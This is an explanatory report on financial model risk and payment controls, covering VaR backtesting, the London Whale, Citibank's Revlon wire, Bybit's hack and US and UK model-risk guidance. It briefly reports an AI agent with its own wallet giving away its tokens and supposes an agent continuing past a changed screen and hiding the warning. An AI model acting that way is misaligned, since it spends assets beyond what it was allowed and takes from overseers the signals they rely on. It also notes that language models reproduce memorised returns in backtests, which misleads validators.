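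In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, introduced a test for banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models. The bank takes the last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the exceedances, the days on which it lost more than its VaR. A correct 99% model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceedances on average. The Committee divided the possible counts into three zones and used the result to set a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

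| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Original capital multiplier | Chance for a correct 99% model | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that each day is independent of the others. The chance of exactly k exceedances in n days, if each day has probability p, is

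C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of n. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceedances with n = 250 and p = 0.01 gives 0.892. So about one correct model in nine leaves the green zone through bad luck. The last column is more worrying. A model with 98% coverage has exceedances twice as often as it should, yet it stays in the green zone almost 44% of the time and reaches the red zone only about once in 33 years.

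More data would make the test much more reliable. Over 1,000 trading days, a bank could reject any model with 15 or more exceedances, which would wrongly reject a correct model about 8% of the time and pass the 98% model only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, long enough for a trading desk's business to change completely. The count also ignores the size of the losses, so a bank that loses ten times its VaR on four days stays in the green zone, while a bank that barely exceeds its VaR on five days does not.

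### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London staff also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012. *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) is the bank's own account, and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is a US Senate subcommittee's.

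In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the bank over the bank-wide limit. Staff were already developing a new VaR model because they considered the old one too conservative, and they pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve it quickly. The new model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, so the office was back under its limit without having to sell anything. During the first quarter the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

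The person who built the model had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers knew this but approved the model after only limited backtesting (running it on past data), on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office did not automate it.

One of the spreadsheets calculated the change in a rate incorrectly. The modeller had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the formula divided it by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, this halved every change. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result should have been 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%. The error lowered the estimated volatility and therefore the VaR.

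In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The two models used different methods, so these figures don't show how much of the near doubling came from the spreadsheet error.

The Basel backtest is bad at detecting small errors, but if run properly it would have found a fault of this size quickly, unless the test period was unusually calm. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and the model estimates volatility at half its true value. Losses would then exceed the model's 99% VaR on about 12% of days. Over 250 days the bank would count about 31 exceedances, far into the red zone. Even 40 days should produce about five, compared with 0.4 for a correct model.

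With a correct VaR, the office would have stayed over its limit in January, and somebody senior would have had to decide, before the positions tripled, whether to shrink the portfolio or openly raise the limit. A correct VaR would still not have forecast the $6.2 billion loss. VaR describes an ordinary bad day, and the bank lost most of this money because it could not sell such large positions without moving the price against itself.

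### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

The usual backtest of a trading strategy calculates what it would have earned on past prices. Firms often summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats cash by 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.8. Many investors would consider a ratio above 1 very good if it were sustained for years.

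A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by luck. The standard error of the annual ratio is roughly 1 ÷ √(years of data), or 0.447 over five years. If a researcher tests one such strategy, the chance of measuring a ratio above 1 is about 1.3%. If the researcher tests 1,000 independent ones and keeps the best, its ratio will typically be about 1.45, because the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean (3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45). This error is called backtest overfitting, and the chosen strategy will typically earn nothing afterwards.

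David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). They first estimate the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, z(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. With N = 1,000 the bracket comes to 3.26, slightly above the exact 3.24. They then compare the winner with this benchmark instead of with zero:

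DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

Φ converts the result into a probability, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution). The formula uses per-period ratios, so annual ratios need to be converted first. The square root in the denominator lowers the score of strategies that earn small steady gains and occasionally suffer a large loss, a pattern that inflates an ordinary Sharpe ratio.

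Suppose the best of the 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over 1,250 trading days. If it were the only strategy tested, its ratio would be about 4.5 standard errors above zero, and almost nobody would attribute that to luck. The deflated ratio, which accounts for choosing the best of 1,000, is about 0.89, below the usual standard of 0.95. The strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to reach that standard.

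N, the number of strategies tried, is hard to establish. Researchers seldom record what they tried and discarded, and many attempts are slight variations of one another, so they amount to fewer than N independent trials. A validator who sees only the winning backtest cannot correct its result for the number of attempts, so firms need to log every backtest when it runs. This will matter more if AI agents do the searching, because an agent could run a million backtests where a person runs a few hundred. For a million worthless strategies, the expected best Sharpe ratio over five years rises to about 2.2.

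### Language models that already know what happened

Developers normally test a trading strategy on data they held back while building it. For example, they might build it on the years to 2020 and test it on 2021 to 2023. With a language model, this separation may fail even if the developer handles the data perfectly. If the supplier trained the model on text up to 2025, that text probably included news reports, company results and commentary about the test period. When the developer gives the model a headline from March 2021 and asks whether the share will rise, the model may reproduce the outcome from its training text instead of predicting it from the headline.

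*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that language models can recall the exact values of key economic and financial variables, including stock returns, from the period covered by their training data, though unevenly across dates and kinds of data. Telling a model to use only information available at the time did not prevent this. Removing company names did not reliably prevent it either, because the models could often identify a company from a few remaining details. A tester therefore can't tell whether a good forecast for a date covered by the training data comes from skill or memory.

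It is less clear how much this inflates a particular backtest. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues trained models only on text that existed at each date and used them to predict the next day's share prices from news. The Sharpe ratios were comparable to those of a much larger model trained without that restriction, and the researchers concluded that the bias from later knowledge was modest in that task. Both results can be right, because judging the tone of a headline probably depends less on memory than answering an open question about where a share price will go. The bias can therefore differ between uses, so a validator has to test for contamination in each one.

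The safest test uses only events from after the training data ends, which leaves little data. If the training data ended six months ago, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is 1 ÷ √0.5 = 1.41. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which is very good, would still do worse than cash over six months about a quarter of the time. Showing that its ratio is above zero at the usual 95% standard takes about 2.7 years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. Researchers have also begun to test AI agents on live markets, where the outcomes cannot have been in the training data, but these tests are just as short.

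### What American regulators expect

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Both agencies signed SR 26-2, as did the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The OCC's parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a handbook for OCC examiners and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

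The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many or complex models may also need it. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank can reserve its most thorough work for material models, meaning those that affect large portfolios or serve an important purpose, and may do little more than list and monitor the rest.

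The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. SR 11-7 was also formally just guidance, but Orrick reports that it was applied more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. A bank that treats every spreadsheet as a model pays for paperwork with money it could use to test the models that matter.

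Some of what the agencies removed would have been relevant at JPMorgan. Orrick notes that the new text no longer discusses VaR backtesting or code checks in detail, and that it puts less weight on separating validators from developers. But the reviewers approved the faulty spreadsheets nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, despite its detailed guidance. The 2012 case is better evidence for giving validators time and the authority to refuse approval than for writing longer guidance.

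SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them, and would probably have excluded Knight's order router. Banks have to test such software under their ordinary technology controls.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

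A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model for detecting fraud.

There is a reasonable case for not issuing detailed guidance on agents in April 2026. It might have been out of date within a year, and a poor rule can be worse than none if banks organise their work around it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was designed for predictable statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The definition of a model also fits agents badly. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details does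 not produce a quantitative estimate, so a validator has no forecasts to compare with outcomes.

The same article criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can pass through all of them without anyone being clearly responsible for it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its agents, despite the exclusion. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks still have to face the risks, even though rapid progress may make definitive guidance impractical.

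The critics are right about the gap, but its legal effect is small. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring SR 26-2 on a fraud model, and they can still treat the use of an untested payment agent as an unsafe practice. The practical effect may be larger. Validation teams get staff and budgets partly because regulators have written down what they expect, and a team that wants to delay an agent's launch now has no regulatory text to cite.

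Bank examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' use of AI, according to a June Reuters report in CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to another Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

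In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It does not seem to have appeared, as the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list of the agency's notices, shows no such request up to 13 November. The FDIC did ask for comments on its technology examinations, in a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate exercise about cybersecurity and technology management.

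The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November and titled after the federal government's new name for AI, gives the agency's examiners a supervisory framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance covers other models. The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners may use it to match their scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and the system's freedom to act. By that measure, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

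Under the OCC's framework, some existing model-risk principles "may be instructive" for validation, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's acknowledgement that validation at a single point in time may not be enough, because a supplier's update or a new prompt can change how a system behaves. A bank could respond by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it several times after every such change. Mayer Brown also notes a suggestion that banks describe an agent's permitted uses in terms they can test. For example, a validator can test an agent against "may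 prepare refunds of up to $500 but must not send them", but not against "helps with customer service".

### The British alternative

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), takes a broader approach and has been in effect since May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models, so coverage depends on how a firm uses models rather than on an asset threshold. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Like the American guidance, SS1/23 sets out what the regulator expects and is not law, but it does not promise that firms will avoid criticism if they depart from it. Each firm must make a named senior manager responsible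 for the whole framework.

The British definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, and SS1/23 does not exclude generative or agentic AI. Under SS1/23, firms should also consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based algorithms that materially affect business decisions, which could include a program like Knight's router. A British bank that wanted to use a language model to decide which payments to hold would therefore probably have to list it as a model and have someone independent validate it. An American bank could do the same under its own policies, but SR 26-2 would not call for it. SS1/23 still gives little detail on methods. It predates banks' use of agents and does not explain how to validate an agent whose supplier can replace the underlying model between two tests.

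## What keeps a large payment from going to the wrong place or in the wrong amount?

Whether $4 million reaches the right supplier depends on a series of checks by people or programs, which compare the payment with an invoice, an approval limit, a name or a bank statement. A validator would find little to test in most payment software because it makes no forecasts. In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, sent out $894 million by mistake after three people had approved the transaction. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion after two people had passed the entry. Both times, somebody found the error by looking at a different record from the one the approvers had used.

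### From invoice to bank statement

The manufacturer in the earlier example, which owes a supplier $4 million, would typically put the payment through seven steps.

| Step | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A bill that doesn't match the order or the goods received | A genuine bill with a fraudster's account number |
| Checker's approval | Typing errors, missing documents, a payment that one dishonest employee invented | An error that the checker's screen hides, or two employees working together |
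| Approval limit | A payment too large for the approver's rank | Several payments just under the limit |
| Payee verification | An account number that belongs to somebody else | A fraudster's account in a convincing name |
| Sanctions screening | A payee or bank on a sanctions list | A wrong amount, or a wrong payee who is on no list |
| Release | Missing approvals, insufficient funds, some duplicates | A mistaken payment with every approval in place |
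| Reconciliation | A difference between the ledger and the bank statement | A mistake that appears in both records |

Maker-checker is a form of segregation of duties, the broader rule that no single person should control enough of a transaction to both commit and hide a fraud. A clerk who can add suppliers and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. Companies try to assign supplier records, payment preparation, approval and reconciliation to different people, but this is difficult when the treasury department has only three people.

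Approval limits rise with seniority. Suppose a manager may approve up to $100,000, the treasurer up to $5 million, and any larger sum needs two senior officers. The treasurer can approve a $4 million payment alone. But a manager could avoid the limit by splitting that payment into forty payments of $100,000, so the system should apply the limits to the total each payee receives over a day or a week.

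Many banks can check whether the name on a payment matches the name on the receiving account. This catches most mistyped account numbers. When a message gives new bank details for a supplier, the company should confirm them by calling a number it already had, because a fraudulent message will probably give the fraudster's own number.

Human checkers miss obvious errors too. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, gives the example of an operator who types $1,000,000 instead of $100,000 and a reviewer who approves it. Swift has a commercial interest in the example because it sells software that checks payments against rules, but the mistake is plausible.

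### How three people approved the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 some of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far, about $7.8 million in total. It did not intend to repay the $894 million of principal, which was not due for another three years. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022) describes what happened next.

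The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make the payment in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. This triggered the interest payments to all lenders. Flexcube would also wire out the principal by default, so staff had to direct it to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside the bank. According to the manual, overriding the default required ticking three boxes, named FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and entering the wash account's number for each. The employee who prepared the transaction ticked only PRINCIPAL.

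Citibank required three people to review each transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye". The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three wrongly believed that the PRINCIPAL box was enough. The maker told the checker by email that the principal was going to the wash account, the checker repeated this in an email to the approver, and the approver replied that it looked good.

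As the checker completed the approval, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. He expected the interest to leave, and the warning gave no amount, so he clicked "yes". Screenshots from that evening did show both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid", but the maker assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account. Like the Flexcube warning, the pop-up that Citigroup's London trader dismissed in 2022 gave no amount.

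At about nine the next morning, the same checker began his routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. By 9:37 he had told the approver that the principal seemed to have left the bank. The approver at first suspected a software fault in Flexcube and warned colleagues about it. During the day, staff worked out that the two unticked boxes were the cause. Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 that afternoon, some twenty hours after the wires.

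Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble. Its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a lender that returned $100 would get back a claim worth $20 to $30.

New York law normally requires people to return money they received by mistake, but makes an exception for some creditors who receive what a debtor owes them and don't know about the mistake. The trial court applied this exception in February 2021, partly because each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. In September 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set that judgment aside because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

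By December all ten managers had agreed to return the money, and about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The judge then dismissed the case, as American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* reports. The share the bank could recover, q in the earlier formula, ended up close to 1, but recovery took more than two years and an appeal that Citibank could have lost.

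### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's larger error cost it almost nothing. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) repeats a Financial Times account based on an internal report and people familiar with the event. In March 2024 a sanctions screen blocked four payments, together worth $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The employee didn't, and a second person who checked the entry missed the mistake.

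Ninety minutes after Citigroup posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later. It said that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

That is easy to believe of $81 trillion, because no bank could pay it, but smaller errors are less protected by their size. The Washington Times (2025) describes another mistaken Citigroup credit, of $6 billion, made when an employee pasted an account number into the amount field. The bank found it on the next business day. According to The Irish Times, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators and risk managers called near misses of that size unusual. Banks do not have to report them, however, so nobody can reliably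 compare Citigroup with its competitors.

A hard block on the amount field would have stopped the $81 trillion entry, even with a limit as high as $1 trillion. It would have let the $6 billion through, and also the Revlon payment, since a bank that administers billion-dollar loans has to be able to send $894 million.

Citigroup found the Revlon error through reconciliation and the $81 trillion credit through a similar check of account balances. It could correct the credit by itself because the money was still on its own books. To recover the Revlon money, which it had already wired out, it needed the recipients' agreement or a court order.

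### Why a fourth approver would hardly have helped

Banks add approvers because they assume each one will catch some of the errors the others miss. If each of three approvers misses one error in ten, independently of the others, then all three miss one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of errors come from something that misleads everyone in the same way, such as a confusing screen or a shared misunderstanding of the manual. If c is that proportion, m is each approver's chance of missing any other error, and n is the number of approvers, the chance that an error gets through is

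P = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

With c = 0.05, m = 0.1 and n = 3, P is about 5.1%, fifty times higher than before. Adding a fourth approver reduces P only to 5.0%, but halving c would nearly halve the errors that get through. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever c is much larger than mⁿ.

The three approvers at Citibank shared a belief about what the PRINCIPAL box did, and the screen seemed to confirm it. Each also received the previous person's conclusion along with the transaction, so the three approvals were in effect the same check repeated.

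The checker approved the payment in the evening and found the error the next morning, within about 40 minutes of starting the reconciliation. He could now see what had actually left the bank, though he was no more skilled or independent than the day before. This suggests that a second source of information can be more useful than a second person for catching honest mistakes. But letting the same employee approve and reconcile payments creates a risk of fraud, because a dishonest employee could use the reconciliation to hide a payment he should not have approved.

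Before the wires went out, Citibank had two records that contradicted them. Revlon had sent only enough money for the interest, so a program that compared incoming with outgoing funds would have found that $894 million too much was going out. At about 5:30 that afternoon, Citibank had also sent the lenders statements of the interest each would receive, and a program could have held every wire that differed from its statement. That program would have needed to read the amounts from the wire instructions, because relying on the PRINCIPAL setting would have repeated the approvers' mistake.

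### Controls on software robots

Firms often give the maker's work to a software robot and leave the approval to a person. A robot that runs by itself on a schedule should have its own credentials, so that an investigator can tell its actions from a clerk's. For "attended" robots, which a person starts and supervises, HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), an evaluation of robots at the US housing department, recommends using the supervising person's credentials and rights instead. The robot then can't open anything that the person couldn't.

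A robot should have only the access its task requires. One that enters invoices needs permission to create payments to existing suppliers, but not to add suppliers, change their bank details or release money. It should not hold both a maker's and a checker's permissions, because it could then approve its own work. Using a second robot as the checker is little better if the same developer wrote both from the same misunderstanding.

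Different people should also develop, test and run a software robot. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide by a network of US government agencies, points out that one person could do all three within days. It recommends that the employee who used to do the task confirm the robot's results in a test environment, and that the administrator who then runs the robot have no access to where developers write its code. For payments above an agreed risk threshold, the guide suggests building human approvals into the robot's workflow, even though this makes it slower.

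Robots also break when someone changes a screen or file they depend on. The guide advises their owners to ask about planned changes and to test the robot on the new version. A moved button may only stop the robot, which is a nuisance, but a robot that keeps running after a change can make an expensive mistake. If a supplier's invoice file switches from dollars to cents, $4 million appears as 400,000,000, and a robot that still reads the column as dollars will prepare a payment of $400 million. It could avoid this by comparing the amount with the purchase order, or by stopping whenever it finds a new column heading. An AI agent might well find the moved button and continue, which avoids a repair but also removes the warning that something has changed.

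A robot needs a separate rule for exceptions, the cases it cannot complete. If it sends a payment, receives no confirmation and tries again, it may pay twice. Before retrying, it should check whether the bank has the original payment. It should also give every payment a unique reference so that the bank can reject a repeat. Swift offers a cruder rule that alerts staff to repeated payments within a set period or blocks them. KfW, the German state development bank, says a configuration error in its ordinary payment software started a loop that sent payments repeatedly without human action. KfW noticed quickly and recovered the overpaid money.

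Other exceptions go to a person, who may no longer know how to do the job. The Federal RPA Community of Practice warns that staff forget more of a process the longer a robot performs it. The $81 trillion credit started when the normal system could not finish a payment and somebody had to use an unfamiliar screen instead, although the mistake was not a robot's.

Organisations do not always follow such rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, had 119 active software robots in December 2022. Its policy required continuous monitoring, weekly reviews of the robots' activity logs and a yearly review of each robot. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the agency did none of these. It had never developed the ability to monitor the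 robots as required, and the staff who were supposed to read the logs had no access to them. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency deleted all three requirements from the policy.

The auditors also found that 55 of the 56 people assigned to run the retired robots kept their access beyond the 14-day limit in the agency's access control policy, and eight still had it during the audit. The agency had not removed any developer's access to the retired robots or the systems behind them, some of which held financial data. When the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire a robot.

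GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The audit is evidence of missing controls, but it reports no such loss and no misdirected payment. The finding is still discouraging, because GSA had set up the group that wrote the federal guide, and GSA's chief financial officer chaired the group.

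### How long a mistake stays recoverable

With traditional batch payments, a company sends its bank a file that the bank processes later. Suppose a robot prepares 200 wrong payments of $20,000 each on a Friday evening. If the bank will not process the file until Monday morning, an employee who notices on Saturday can cancel all $4 million. With instant payments, the recipients could have spent the money by Saturday, because these systems work at night and on weekends, deliver money within seconds and normally make payments final at once.

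Slower clearing gives a recipient less chance to spend a mistaken payment before it is stopped, but it can also delay the refund. After a fault at Commonwealth Bank of Australia sent customers' payments more than once, iTnews' *CBA Netbank app error causes mistaken multiple payments* explained that the money usually has to reach and clear in the recipient's account before the recipient's bank can send it back. Some banks took up to two working days to process payments, so customers had to wait for their refunds.

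A company can keep some of the old delay by holding large payments, or first payments to a new account. Holding $4 million for one day at 5% annual interest costs about $550. If the hold saves $3 million whenever a payment is wrong, it is worth the cost if at least one in about 5,500 such payments is wrong. The company can avoid that cost by preparing the payment a day early. This doesn't work for payments that can't wait, such as the cash a clearing house demands after a sharp fall in prices.

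The hold also has to include a new check. Holding the Revlon payment overnight would have achieved nothing if the same three people had looked at the same screen again in the morning. Running the reconciliation on the planned wires before releasing them would probably have stopped the mistaken payment.

A bank can recover a final payment if the recipient is honest or the receiving bank freezes the money in time. Citibank's situation was unusually favourable because the recipients were established investment firms that it could identify and sue. It filed its lawsuits six to nine days after the mistake, and the trial court promptly barred the firms from moving the disputed money, but a fraudster would have emptied the account long before then.

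The trial court also suggested a simple way to make mistaken payments easier to recover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021). Before each payment, a bank would tell the recipient the exact amount and what it covers, and add that any excess is an error the recipient may not keep. Citibank's statements to the Revlon lenders mentioned only interest but contained no such warning. Software can add one to every notice, and a recipient who has read it can hardly claim not to have known that an excess payment was a mistake.

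## How are digital assets and physical cash kept safe when machines handle them?

Citibank recovered its money because it could identify the recipients and take them to court. The owner of a digital asset such as bitcoin often can't do either. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, exist only as entries on a blockchain, a record of transfers copied across thousands of computers. No bank runs the record, so nobody can freeze an account on request, and the recipient may be known only by an address.

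### Keys, signatures and waiting periods

Keeping digital assets safe mostly means keeping private keys safe. A private key is a very large secret number that the owner's software uses to compute a digital signature for each transfer of coins. The network's computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough coins, but they can't check whether the owner meant to send them. A thief who copies the key can therefore make transfers that the network accepts as valid. If the owner loses the only copy of the key, nobody can move the coins again.

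Each new block of transfers builds on the earlier ones, so undoing a transfer requires most of the network to agree to change the record for everyone. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to something like this in 2016, after a thief took coins from an investment fund called The DAO, but a minority refused and kept using the old version as a separate currency. A victim today can realistically only ask the recipient to return the coins, or ask an exchange to freeze them if they turn up there.

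Custodians usually require several signatures for a transfer. In a three-of-five wallet, five people each hold a key and any three can approve a transfer. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are stolen that year is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a wallet controlled by a single key. The owner can also lose two keys and still move the coins.

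Another method, called multi-party computation, splits a single key into shares. The computers holding the shares calculate a signature together without assembling the whole key. This works on networks that don't support several signatures, but the blockchain shows only one ordinary signature, so the custodian has to keep its own record of who took part.

Exchanges keep most of their coins in offline cold wallets and a smaller amount in hot wallets connected to the internet. Software can sign customers' withdrawals from a hot wallet automatically, and a fault in that software can lose no more than the wallet contains. The same limit makes sense for an AI agent with its own wallet, since one such agent has already given away its tokens.

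A custodian can also limit withdrawals to a list of permitted addresses. The list offers little protection if a thief can add an address and use it immediately, so new addresses should become usable only after a delay, perhaps of a day. Delaying large withdrawals gives staff some of the time they would have to stop a slow bank payment.

### Bybit: three signatures and one false screen

On 21 February 2025, staff at the crypto exchange Bybit approved what they thought was a routine transfer from a cold wallet to a "warm" one, which is easier to use for daily business. At least three people had to sign, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers used Safe{Wallet}, an outside service that displays proposed transactions and collects signatures.

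The Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, broke into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the hackers replaced code in the service's website, targeting only certain Bybit wallets. The signers saw the transfer they expected but signed a different transaction. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports from the investigation that the hackers gained control of the cold wallet and emptied it. They took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

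Bybit (2025) said that outside investigators had found no sign of a breach in its systems. The wallet service's team, in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), said that reviewers had found no vulnerability in its source code or smart contracts, the programs on the blockchain that control the wallets. Both statements may well be true, but they are not very reassuring, because the hackers didn't need to steal any keys. They misled the keys' owners into signing for them. The one-in-13,000 calculation assumes that a thief has to attack each key separately, but here compromising one developer's computer was enough to mislead every signer, much as one confusing screen misled all three approvers at Citibank.

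Decoding the transaction independently would have exposed the fraud. Signers approve a string of data that people can't easily read. A separate program that takes nothing from the wallet's website can translate this data into an instruction, a destination and an amount, and compare them with the transfer the company authorised. If anything differs, the program blocks the transaction before signing. It should run on a different computer, and preferably come from a different supplier, so that one break-in can't corrupt both the check and what the signer sees on screen.

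Bybit's signers could have used their hardware wallets, small devices that store keys, as a partial check. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Those details can be hard for a person to check because such devices often show a complicated transaction only as a long code. The wallet service's team called making transactions easier to verify an "ecosystem-wide challenge" and promised to lead work on it.

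A list of permitted addresses would have helped only if it had been enforced by something other than the website and had also blocked instructions that change who controls the wallet.

Bybit (2026) valued the theft at $1.5 billion. By August 2026, almost eighteen months after the theft, the company had recovered about $48.4 million, or 3%, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. Bybit has sued North Korea, and a US court has prohibited the unidentified holders of certain stolen assets from moving them. Courts can enforce such an order through exchanges, but it is difficult to enforce when hackers hold their own keys.

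### Paxos: $300 trillion of new dollars

Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Normally, according to Falk's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the actual amount was 300 trillion), Paxos creates, or "mints", tokens when a customer deposits dollars and destroys, or "burns", them when the customer withdraws the dollars. The number of tokens should therefore match the money in reserve.

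At 3:12 p.m. on 15 October 2025, Paxos mistakenly minted $300 trillion of PYUSD, more than twice the world's estimated annual output. Paxos attributed the mistake to an "internal technical error" during an internal transfer, in an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Paxos Accidentally Mints $300 Trillion ‘Excess’ PayPal Stablecoin*. It burned the tokens within 30 minutes, according to The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025).

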